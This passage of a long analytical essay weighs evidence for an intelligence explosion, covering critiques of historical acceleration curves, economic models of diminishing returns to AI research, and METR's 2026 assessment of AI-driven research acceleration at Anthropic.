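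Real gaps do not shrink so regularly, so Tsirel tried random lists. In one, the ratio between neighbouring gaps varied from 1.26 to 13.86, and the hyperbola fitted almost as well as before. In another, some gaps grew longer towards the present, and the fit was only slightly worse. The fit stays close because each gap is part of the time left, so early milestones nearly always have long gaps and late ones short gaps. The chart also covers more than eight powers of ten, so a gap that is 26 per cent too long, like the one after the fall of Rome, still falls almost on the line. An R² of 0.999 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

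The end date is also less certain than the fit suggests. Moving it by thirty years makes almost no difference to the fit where milestones are a million years apart, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. With *C* fixed at 2.054, the gap after the Industrial Revolution gives 2032, the gap after modern physics gives 2003, and the gap after the transistor gives 2042. The date also depends on the method. Panov assumed that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and got 2004 from the same list that Korotayev used to get 2027. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had calculated 1981 from his own series. An expert interviewed in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* says that one singularity occurred in 2018 and that another will follow in about 2106.

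Tsirel adds that a list whose last cluster fell around 1900, with events such as railways, the telephone and the revolution in physics, would give an equally good curve that ended long ago. He also invented population histories in which industry took off in ancient Rome, in Song China, or in Japan after the year 2000 with no European example to follow. Hyperbolas fitted these at least as well as the real history. Part of the agreement was guaranteed, because he gave each invented history the real growth after the population passed 800 million, but the exercise still shows how easily a hyperbola fits very different pasts.

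### Who chooses the milestones

The lists favor the history of humans and their relatives. In the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, all twenty milestones of the last 55 million years concern primates or people. They include the first orangutan and the earliest burials, but not the spread of grasses or the evolution of whales. A list that followed the ancestors of any other living species would cover just as much time, but it would lose most of the crowding near the present, because most of the recent milestones are human inventions. Modis acknowledges this bias and defends it, writing that "the human point of view is all that counts". That is a reasonable choice for measuring how fast human life is changing, but a poor basis for a law of the universe.

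The choice of milestones also varies among people. The fall of Rome, for example, was not a milestone in Peru. Tsirel points out that the turning points would differ greatly from the viewpoint of China, the Muslim world or the Americas before Columbus.

Memory also distorts the list, because we know recent events better and fewer distant ones stand out. The list would therefore grow denser towards the present even if change had been steady, and Modis concedes that this effect alone would be enough to explain the pattern. When a friend told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. Tsirel describes a related bias in biology, where list-makers give a new family or genus in the recent past the same weight as a new kingdom or class in the distant past.

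He also compared the lists with the geological time scale, which rests mainly on fossils and was not designed to show acceleration. Its periods follow one another at an almost constant pace from the Cambrian to the Jurassic, roughly 400 million years, and get shorter from the Cretaceous onwards. The geological scale has its own conventions and is not necessarily a truer record, but the comparison shows that the smooth acceleration depends on who divides up the past.

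Korotayev began with similar doubts and still has many complaints about how the milestones were chosen and dated, but the agreement between the curves fitted to the two lists persuaded him to take the lists seriously. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists, yet the two fitted curves have almost the same constant and end dates two years apart.

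This rules out the possibility that one man copied the other or that either picked events to suit the formula. It does not answer the objection about memory, because both compilers looked back at the same past from the end of the twentieth century, and a shared bias would make even independent lists agree. Tsirel suspects a psychological cause: people feel sure that two things differ in scale only when one is at least two and a half to three times as large as the other, and may unconsciously space their milestones accordingly. He does not test this directly, but he notes that geologists often use similar ratios when they rank layers and structures by size.

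Panov instead defends his choice of revolutions by the criteria he applied. Each revolution has to resolve a global crisis that the dominant form of life or way of living had brought on itself, as when early microbes poisoned the air with oxygen, so a crisis caused by a chance meteorite does not count. Tsirel admires the criteria but doubts that the events meet them. Before James Watt's engine, a shortage of wood in England and the inefficiency of the existing steam pumps hardly amounted to a worldwide crisis. Panov's list also includes the end of the dinosaurs, which scientists usually attribute to an asteroid, the kind of cause his criteria exclude.

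Population provides better support because it is a quantity rather than a selection of events, though the ancient figures are rough. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew about 2.8 times between one revolution in human history and the next, close to the factor by which the gaps between Panov's milestones shrink. If more people make more discoveries, both curves should rise together. This is good evidence that some of the acceleration in human history is real, and Tsirel agrees that denying it would be strange. But Kremer's mechanism depends on inventors, so it cannot explain a curve that starts billions of years before humans existed. It also ties the milestones to a growth pattern that ended about half a century ago.

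A single law does not seem to cover all of cosmic history. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024), who gave Kurzweil's chart its most precise formula, identifies two patterns, one of which is a decelerating phase in the first few billion years of the universe. This conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that a single accelerating process has run since the Big Bang.

### The charge of historicism

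Some critics think these curves rest on a philosophy of history rather than on data. The historian Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw history as a unified process with a built-in goal, like an acorn that grows into an oak. This view gives meaning to the past and comfort about the future. Bess objects that nobody could confirm or refute it without seeing all of history from outside. It also leaves out how easily the process could have ended, for instance in a nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

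The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws from which its course can be foretold. He distinguished prophecy, which announces what will happen whatever we do, from technological prediction, which tells us what would follow if we took certain steps. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two, because writers treat it both as something people will build and as something beyond their understanding. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accuses Kurzweil and more recent forecasts about AI of historicism. Popper also insisted that a trend is not a law, since it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. World population, for example, followed a hyperbola for centuries but left it within a few years, when families began to have fewer children.

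The charge fits Kurzweil's talk of destiny and cosmic purpose. It fits his curve less well, because the curve gives dates that people can check, even if they argue about what to count. Several of his opponents are open to the same charge. Modis writes that society regulates runaway trends by itself, and that campaigners against nuclear power behave like "puppets" of deeper forces. His S-curve is as much a law of history as Kurzweil's exponential, and leaves people just as little to decide. Good, by contrast, makes what Popper called a technological prediction, that if people build a certain kind of machine, certain results will follow. His argument does not depend on any pattern in the past.

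### What the curves say about machine intelligence

AI appears in these charts only as a label for a point. Modis thought the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, but the calculation would be the same if it were a cure for ageing. The formula has no terms for computers, researchers or algorithms, so it cannot show whether machines will surpass people, or whether a machine that does could design a better one.

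Modis gives reasons other than the curve for doubting superintelligence. He expects computing power to fall far short of Kurzweil's forecasts because people will stop wanting more of it, as they stopped wanting faster cars. The comparison is weak because someone with more computers can set them to work on more problems, while a driver can use only one car's speed. Modis also notes that the most intelligent people are seldom the richest or most powerful. This resembles Chollet's argument about people with high IQs, and Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too.

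Accelerating change and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other, so neither a slowdown nor a continued rise in the pace of milestones would show whether an explosion is coming.

The population curve is more relevant to AI than the milestones are, because there is a mechanism behind it. People produced inventions, inventions supported more people, and the loop broke when prosperity no longer led to larger families. Automated researchers could restore the loop, since a company that improves its software can run more of them on the same computers without waiting for the human population to grow. Growth might then become hyperbolic again for a time, as it does in some models of AI research. That would depend on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make, which lists of milestones don't measure.

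## Whether returns to AI research diminish too fast

Better AI increases the amount of research done, which could restart the feedback loop that once drove population growth. But the discoveries that remain tend to get harder with each one made, so an intelligence explosion can happen only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of these two effects in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a program gets out of a given computer, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The speed of improvement is

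*dA/dt* = *R*ᵃ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ

The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, so software goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and the percentage gain shrinks each year.

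Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. In suitable units, the equation becomes

*dA/dt* = *A*¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The percentage growth rate now rises with *A* if *a* is larger than *b*, and falls if *a* is smaller. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the ratio *a*/*b*, so the rate rises only when *r* exceeds 1. The table sets *b* to 1 and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

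| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| All further doublings included | 7.7 years | no limit | no limit |

At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 times as long as the first. At 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Software still improves a thousandfold, but the improvement takes twenty years and keeps slowing down.

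When *r* is 1.2, growth accelerates gently. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times better, but its percentage growth rate has only quadrupled. An *r* just above 1 would therefore satisfy the mathematical condition without producing the sudden change that most people associate with an explosion.

### The case for slowing growth

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth in machine intelligence is likely to slow. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

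He begins with the burden of proof. Growth so fast and prolonged would be very unusual, so he thinks we should consider it improbable until someone produces strong evidence for it, which requires more than showing that it is physically possible.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where you catch the easy fish first and the wary ones remain. Each billion dollars of American drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and engineers kept Moore's law going because the industry spent so much more on research. Automated researchers would face the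 same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

Bottlenecks could also slow AI progress. If engineers make nine tenths of a program's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. Improving AI also involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and a delay in any of these could hold up the whole process. Chipmaking faces both physical and financial limits. Circuits overheat, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

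Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-millionfold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

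He finds no adequate answer to these points in Chalmers or Bostrom. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries were still available. That one case is weak evidence that returns would hold up over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but could not have designed a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything.

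Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve. Programmers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, a system could learn from a much larger library, and its owners could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three could improve a system but sees no reason to think they would make it superintelligent. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress and have gained only so much from it. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system's general reasoning might become good enough to drive its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

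To argue for hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. This would mean that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, falls as capacity rises. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and that a chip's capacity is not its intelligence.

### Ideas can get harder while growth speeds up

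Putting figures from the history of Moore's law into the growth equation supports a different conclusion. If *A* and *R* have both grown at steady percentage rates, the extra research must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, and *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. By this measure, *r* for chips was about 5.

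Ideas for improving chips clearly did get harder to find, but not fast enough to have prevented an explosion if the chips themselves had done all the research. But people designed the chips, and a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much design work. Thorstad's examples show that *b* is greater than zero, which most proponents accept, but an explosion fizzles out only if *b* is also greater than *a*.

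His reply to Bostrom about effort fails for a similar reason. Bostrom defined recalcitrance by the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, not one per cent. In 2014 engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, which is almost as steep a fall in recalcitrance as Bostrom supposed. The stronger objection is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence.

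The chess evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating, the usual measure of skill at chess and Go, is the logarithm of a player's strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how much better the program has become at designing machines.

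Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that does grow exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since provided a candidate, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown at least exponentially in recent years, but Ord warns against reading them as a scale of intelligence. A model that became perfectly reliable at the kind of task tested would have an infinite time horizon but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

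These replies weaken the argument that growth must slow early, but they don't meet the burden of proof. How much proof is needed depends on the claim. A rise to minds as far above us as we are above mice could require *r* to stay above 1 for a very long time, but in the example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes more than ten times as fast after nine doublings. Easy discoveries will run out eventually, but statistics on drugs and crops don't show whether that happens in AI before or after the ninth doubling.

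### Estimates for AI software

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated *r* for AI software by comparing how fast software became more efficient in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists it alongside his own estimate and those of three other groups. Of these groups, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill made the estimates that Chan and colleagues used.

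| Estimate | Data | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

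Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The agreement across the six rows is also weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the estimates share authors, methods and data. The estimates do rule out the sceptical position that returns to AI software research diminish as fast as those in the drug industry, since *r* would then be far below 1, and none of the central values is that low.

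### Cheaper researchers and better ones

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single *r* hides an important distinction between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, while capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. He separates the two because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this implausible.

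In his model, an explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets a lot of cheap work on some tasks but must wait for people to do the others. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the company must spread the same computing power across all of them, so the number of automated researchers never grows, and a fixed workforce cannot keep up with problems that are getting harder.

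He estimates the return on efficiency from two growth rates. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This is a pooled estimate that gives most weight to the prices of models anyone can download. The staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. An explosion requires slightly more than 2.

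Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. He attributes a little under half of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still have to do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

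To allow for uncertainty, he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends on the ranges he chose, and the data come from a period when people still did most of the research.

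His more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Estimates of this growth rate differ widely. One is more than threefold a year, and another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 9 per cent.

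The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. It uses 96 tasks to represent all AI research and assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But some short research tasks, such as deciding which result is worth pursuing, could be harder to automate than many long ones. The model also treats an AI that outdoes the best people at a task only as a more efficient worker, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgement might speed up everything else.

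### The strength of the loop so far

Estimates of *r* usually describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could sustain itself now, when AI does only part of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (*r*), the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or computers.

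They take *r* to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

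The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and faster engineers do not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

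This conclusion depends heavily on their value for *r*. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the same 9 per cent would be enough. With the 0.83 from chess programs, it would rise to almost 19 per cent. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise if the latest improvements helped researchers much more than the early ones did.

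### Acceleration that stops short of infinity

Even if *r* is above 1, the opening table's total of 7.7 years requires later doublings to take less than a second. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help to build the next. He calls this period the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

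If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The process then never reaches infinity, however large the gain in each generation. Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly reach some minimum.

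Growth can still be faster than exponential. If an AI system's capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, it will become enormous but never infinite. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortens the time each new generation takes, become exponential at a very fast rate once that time can fall no further, and finally level off.

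Ord also warns that returns over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode, because they may change later. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models such a change. He divides the research gain from an improvement by the rate at which further research gets harder, and the loop amplifies itself while this ratio is above 1. If the gain stays at 4 while the rate at which research gets harder rises from 2 to 4 by the time AI is halfway to the limit of current methods, the ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the amplification ends there unless someone finds a better method.

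Cunningham and Manish Shetty use apple-picking to illustrate a similar possibility. If AI can reach apples only up to a certain height, plentiful AI labour will soon strip the lower branches, and further progress will have to wait for a system that can reach higher. Cunningham and colleagues add that a spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the process. If two steps each account for half of the computing cost and AI makes one of them free, efficiency doubles and then stops rising.

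Companies also learn from one another, which could keep the process going. In Burtsev's model, an industry can amplify its own progress even when no single company can. Suppose that an improvement worth 1 at each of two companies leads to further gains at each, worth 0.7 from its own research and 0.4 from what it learns from its rival. Either company's gains would shrink each round if it worked alone, but with both companies, each round's gains are 1.1 times the last. Estimates based on one company could therefore miss part of the feedback.

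### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's calculation leaves out computing power for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training runs.

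If labour and experiments contribute equally to research, in the sense that *R* is the square root of their product, doubling the number of automated researchers on a fixed stock of computers raises *R* by only 41 per cent. An *r* of 1.2 would then have the effect of an *r* of 0.6, and growth would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers contribute nothing once the computers are fully used. But if they can choose better experiments, or learn as much from small ones, the fixed stock of computers could slow research only slightly. More efficient software would also mean that many experiments need less computing power.

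In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and computing to estimate how easily researchers' labour can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Training runs may be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the improvements that made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In Tadepalli's summary, these improvements produced a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency, but only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If companies stopped building larger computers, these gains might stop, however many automated researchers they had. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may instead have arisen because researchers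 expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of computing power, they might have found different methods.

A company can also use its AI's earnings to buy more computers. This adds another feedback loop, but a slower one, because data centres and their power supply take time to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States.

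### An experiment to measure *r*

The historical estimates infer *r* from years in which researchers, computers and methods all changed at once. A laboratory could separate their effects by asking similar teams to make the same model more efficient and randomly assigning them different amounts of labour. If teams with twice the labour made 80 per cent more progress, 2ᵃ would be 1.8 and *a* about 0.85. The laboratory would then repeat the test with the original amount of labour after efficiency had doubled. If the percentage gain were now 40 per cent smaller, 2ᵇ would be 1/0.6, *b* would be about 0.74 and *r* about 1.15. If the gain were 50 per cent smaller, *b* would be 1 and *r* only 0.85. The experiment would have to be large, because a small error in either measurement could make *r* appear to be above 1 when it is below, or the reverse.

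The study would also have to vary computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of both labour and computing power for experiments. If doubling labour alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, computing power would be a weak constraint. If doubling labour alone achieved very little, a shortage of computing power could stop the explosion even where the historical *r* is well above 1.

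Such an experiment would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. Laboratories could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which would also be closer to the situation that matters. Or laboratories could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, and any short trial might capture only the easiest improvements.

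Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose the computing power used to train models since 2024, total spending on research, and how that spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They could find almost no public data on how much companies spend on those AI systems.

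## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Whether AI already speeds up AI research is a separate question from how quickly the returns diminish, and researchers can answer it sooner by measuring. An intelligence explosion has to begin with such a speed-up, but a speed-up can also stay modest or fade. Until late 2026, when Anthropic let METR look inside the company, outsiders could judge only from released models and what the companies chose to publish.

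### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test scores, staff polls, headcount, the computing power used for training, the amount of code staff produced, and the company's spending on running AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

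The test scores covered models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

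METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

On these figures, AI's role is smaller than the headline suggests. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 1.9, AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that contribution the pace would be about 1.2, so AI raises it by roughly 60 per cent. This calculation leaves out any speedup from the AI that some of Anthropic's staff were already using before October 2025.

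The same figures also imply that software research sped up by more than overall progress did. If half of the old progress came from larger training runs, and that half continued at its old rate, software research must supply 1.4 of the new 1.9, which is 2.8 times its old contribution of 0.5. The true split is uncertain, but software research must have sped up by more than overall progress if larger training runs supplied some of the old progress and their contribution did not accelerate.

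Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress within twelve months, such as too little data, too little computing power for training or experiments, or running out of ideas for better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant obstacle, which is relevant to the worry that experiments will hold up automated researchers. However, METR changed its view several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current one.

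### How much the estimate can support

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check why METR saw no serious obstacle. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

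METR disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Neither fact gives a strong reason to think the estimate is too high, since a company that has called for a slower pace and is about to sell shares to the public could have reasons to want either a higher or a lower estimate.

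The size of the acceleration depends on how METR does the calculation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, reasonable alternatives give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier figures are too low, 1.9 is probably an overestimate.

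The ratio also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that there are reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical rate for those years were 30 per cent higher, the same recent progress would be about 1.5 times the baseline.

The index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on these tasks. A model could improve quickly at them without getting much better at choosing which research question to pursue. The index could also understate progress, because its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen further by the time METR finished. Many of the tests are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues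 (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Staff opinion is the weakest evidence. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. For example, if AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast. That split is hypothetical, however, and a different one would give a different overall speedup.

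METR had itself criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. In May, its review of the company's February risk report objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated replies, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey that METR published the same month, respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how much such claims imply when taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic could give up AI without loss if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

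Anthropic's estimate from the summer was close to METR's. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's public report in August said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The agreement between METR and Anthropic only mildly supports either's conclusions, because both relied on Anthropic's data.

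### The case that nothing had changed

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argued that no acceleration was visible. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

The public record gave this view considerable support. According to Epoch AI's September figures, the best score on its index had risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Outside tests of single models were also limited. METR had ten business days and used five tasks for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. Zvi thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, but he grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate.

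METR's data weaken the part of Naam's case that depends on released models. Anthropic was using better models than the public could test, and Zvi writes that the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A flat public trend is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside a laboratory. But the data don't address Naam's point about OpenAI's research tasks, since METR studied only Anthropic. Scores on checkable tests could also climb while performance on real research barely improves. And the figure of 1.4 for all developers is fairly close to what Naam saw.

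### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much research their systems do, and outsiders cannot verify either set.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when leading, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from the company's data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the growth curve used. If the share had kept multiplying at its February-to-August rate, it would have passed 100 per cent in November, so the growth has to slow at some point.

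The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The gain would be smaller if people spent some of the saved time checking the results.

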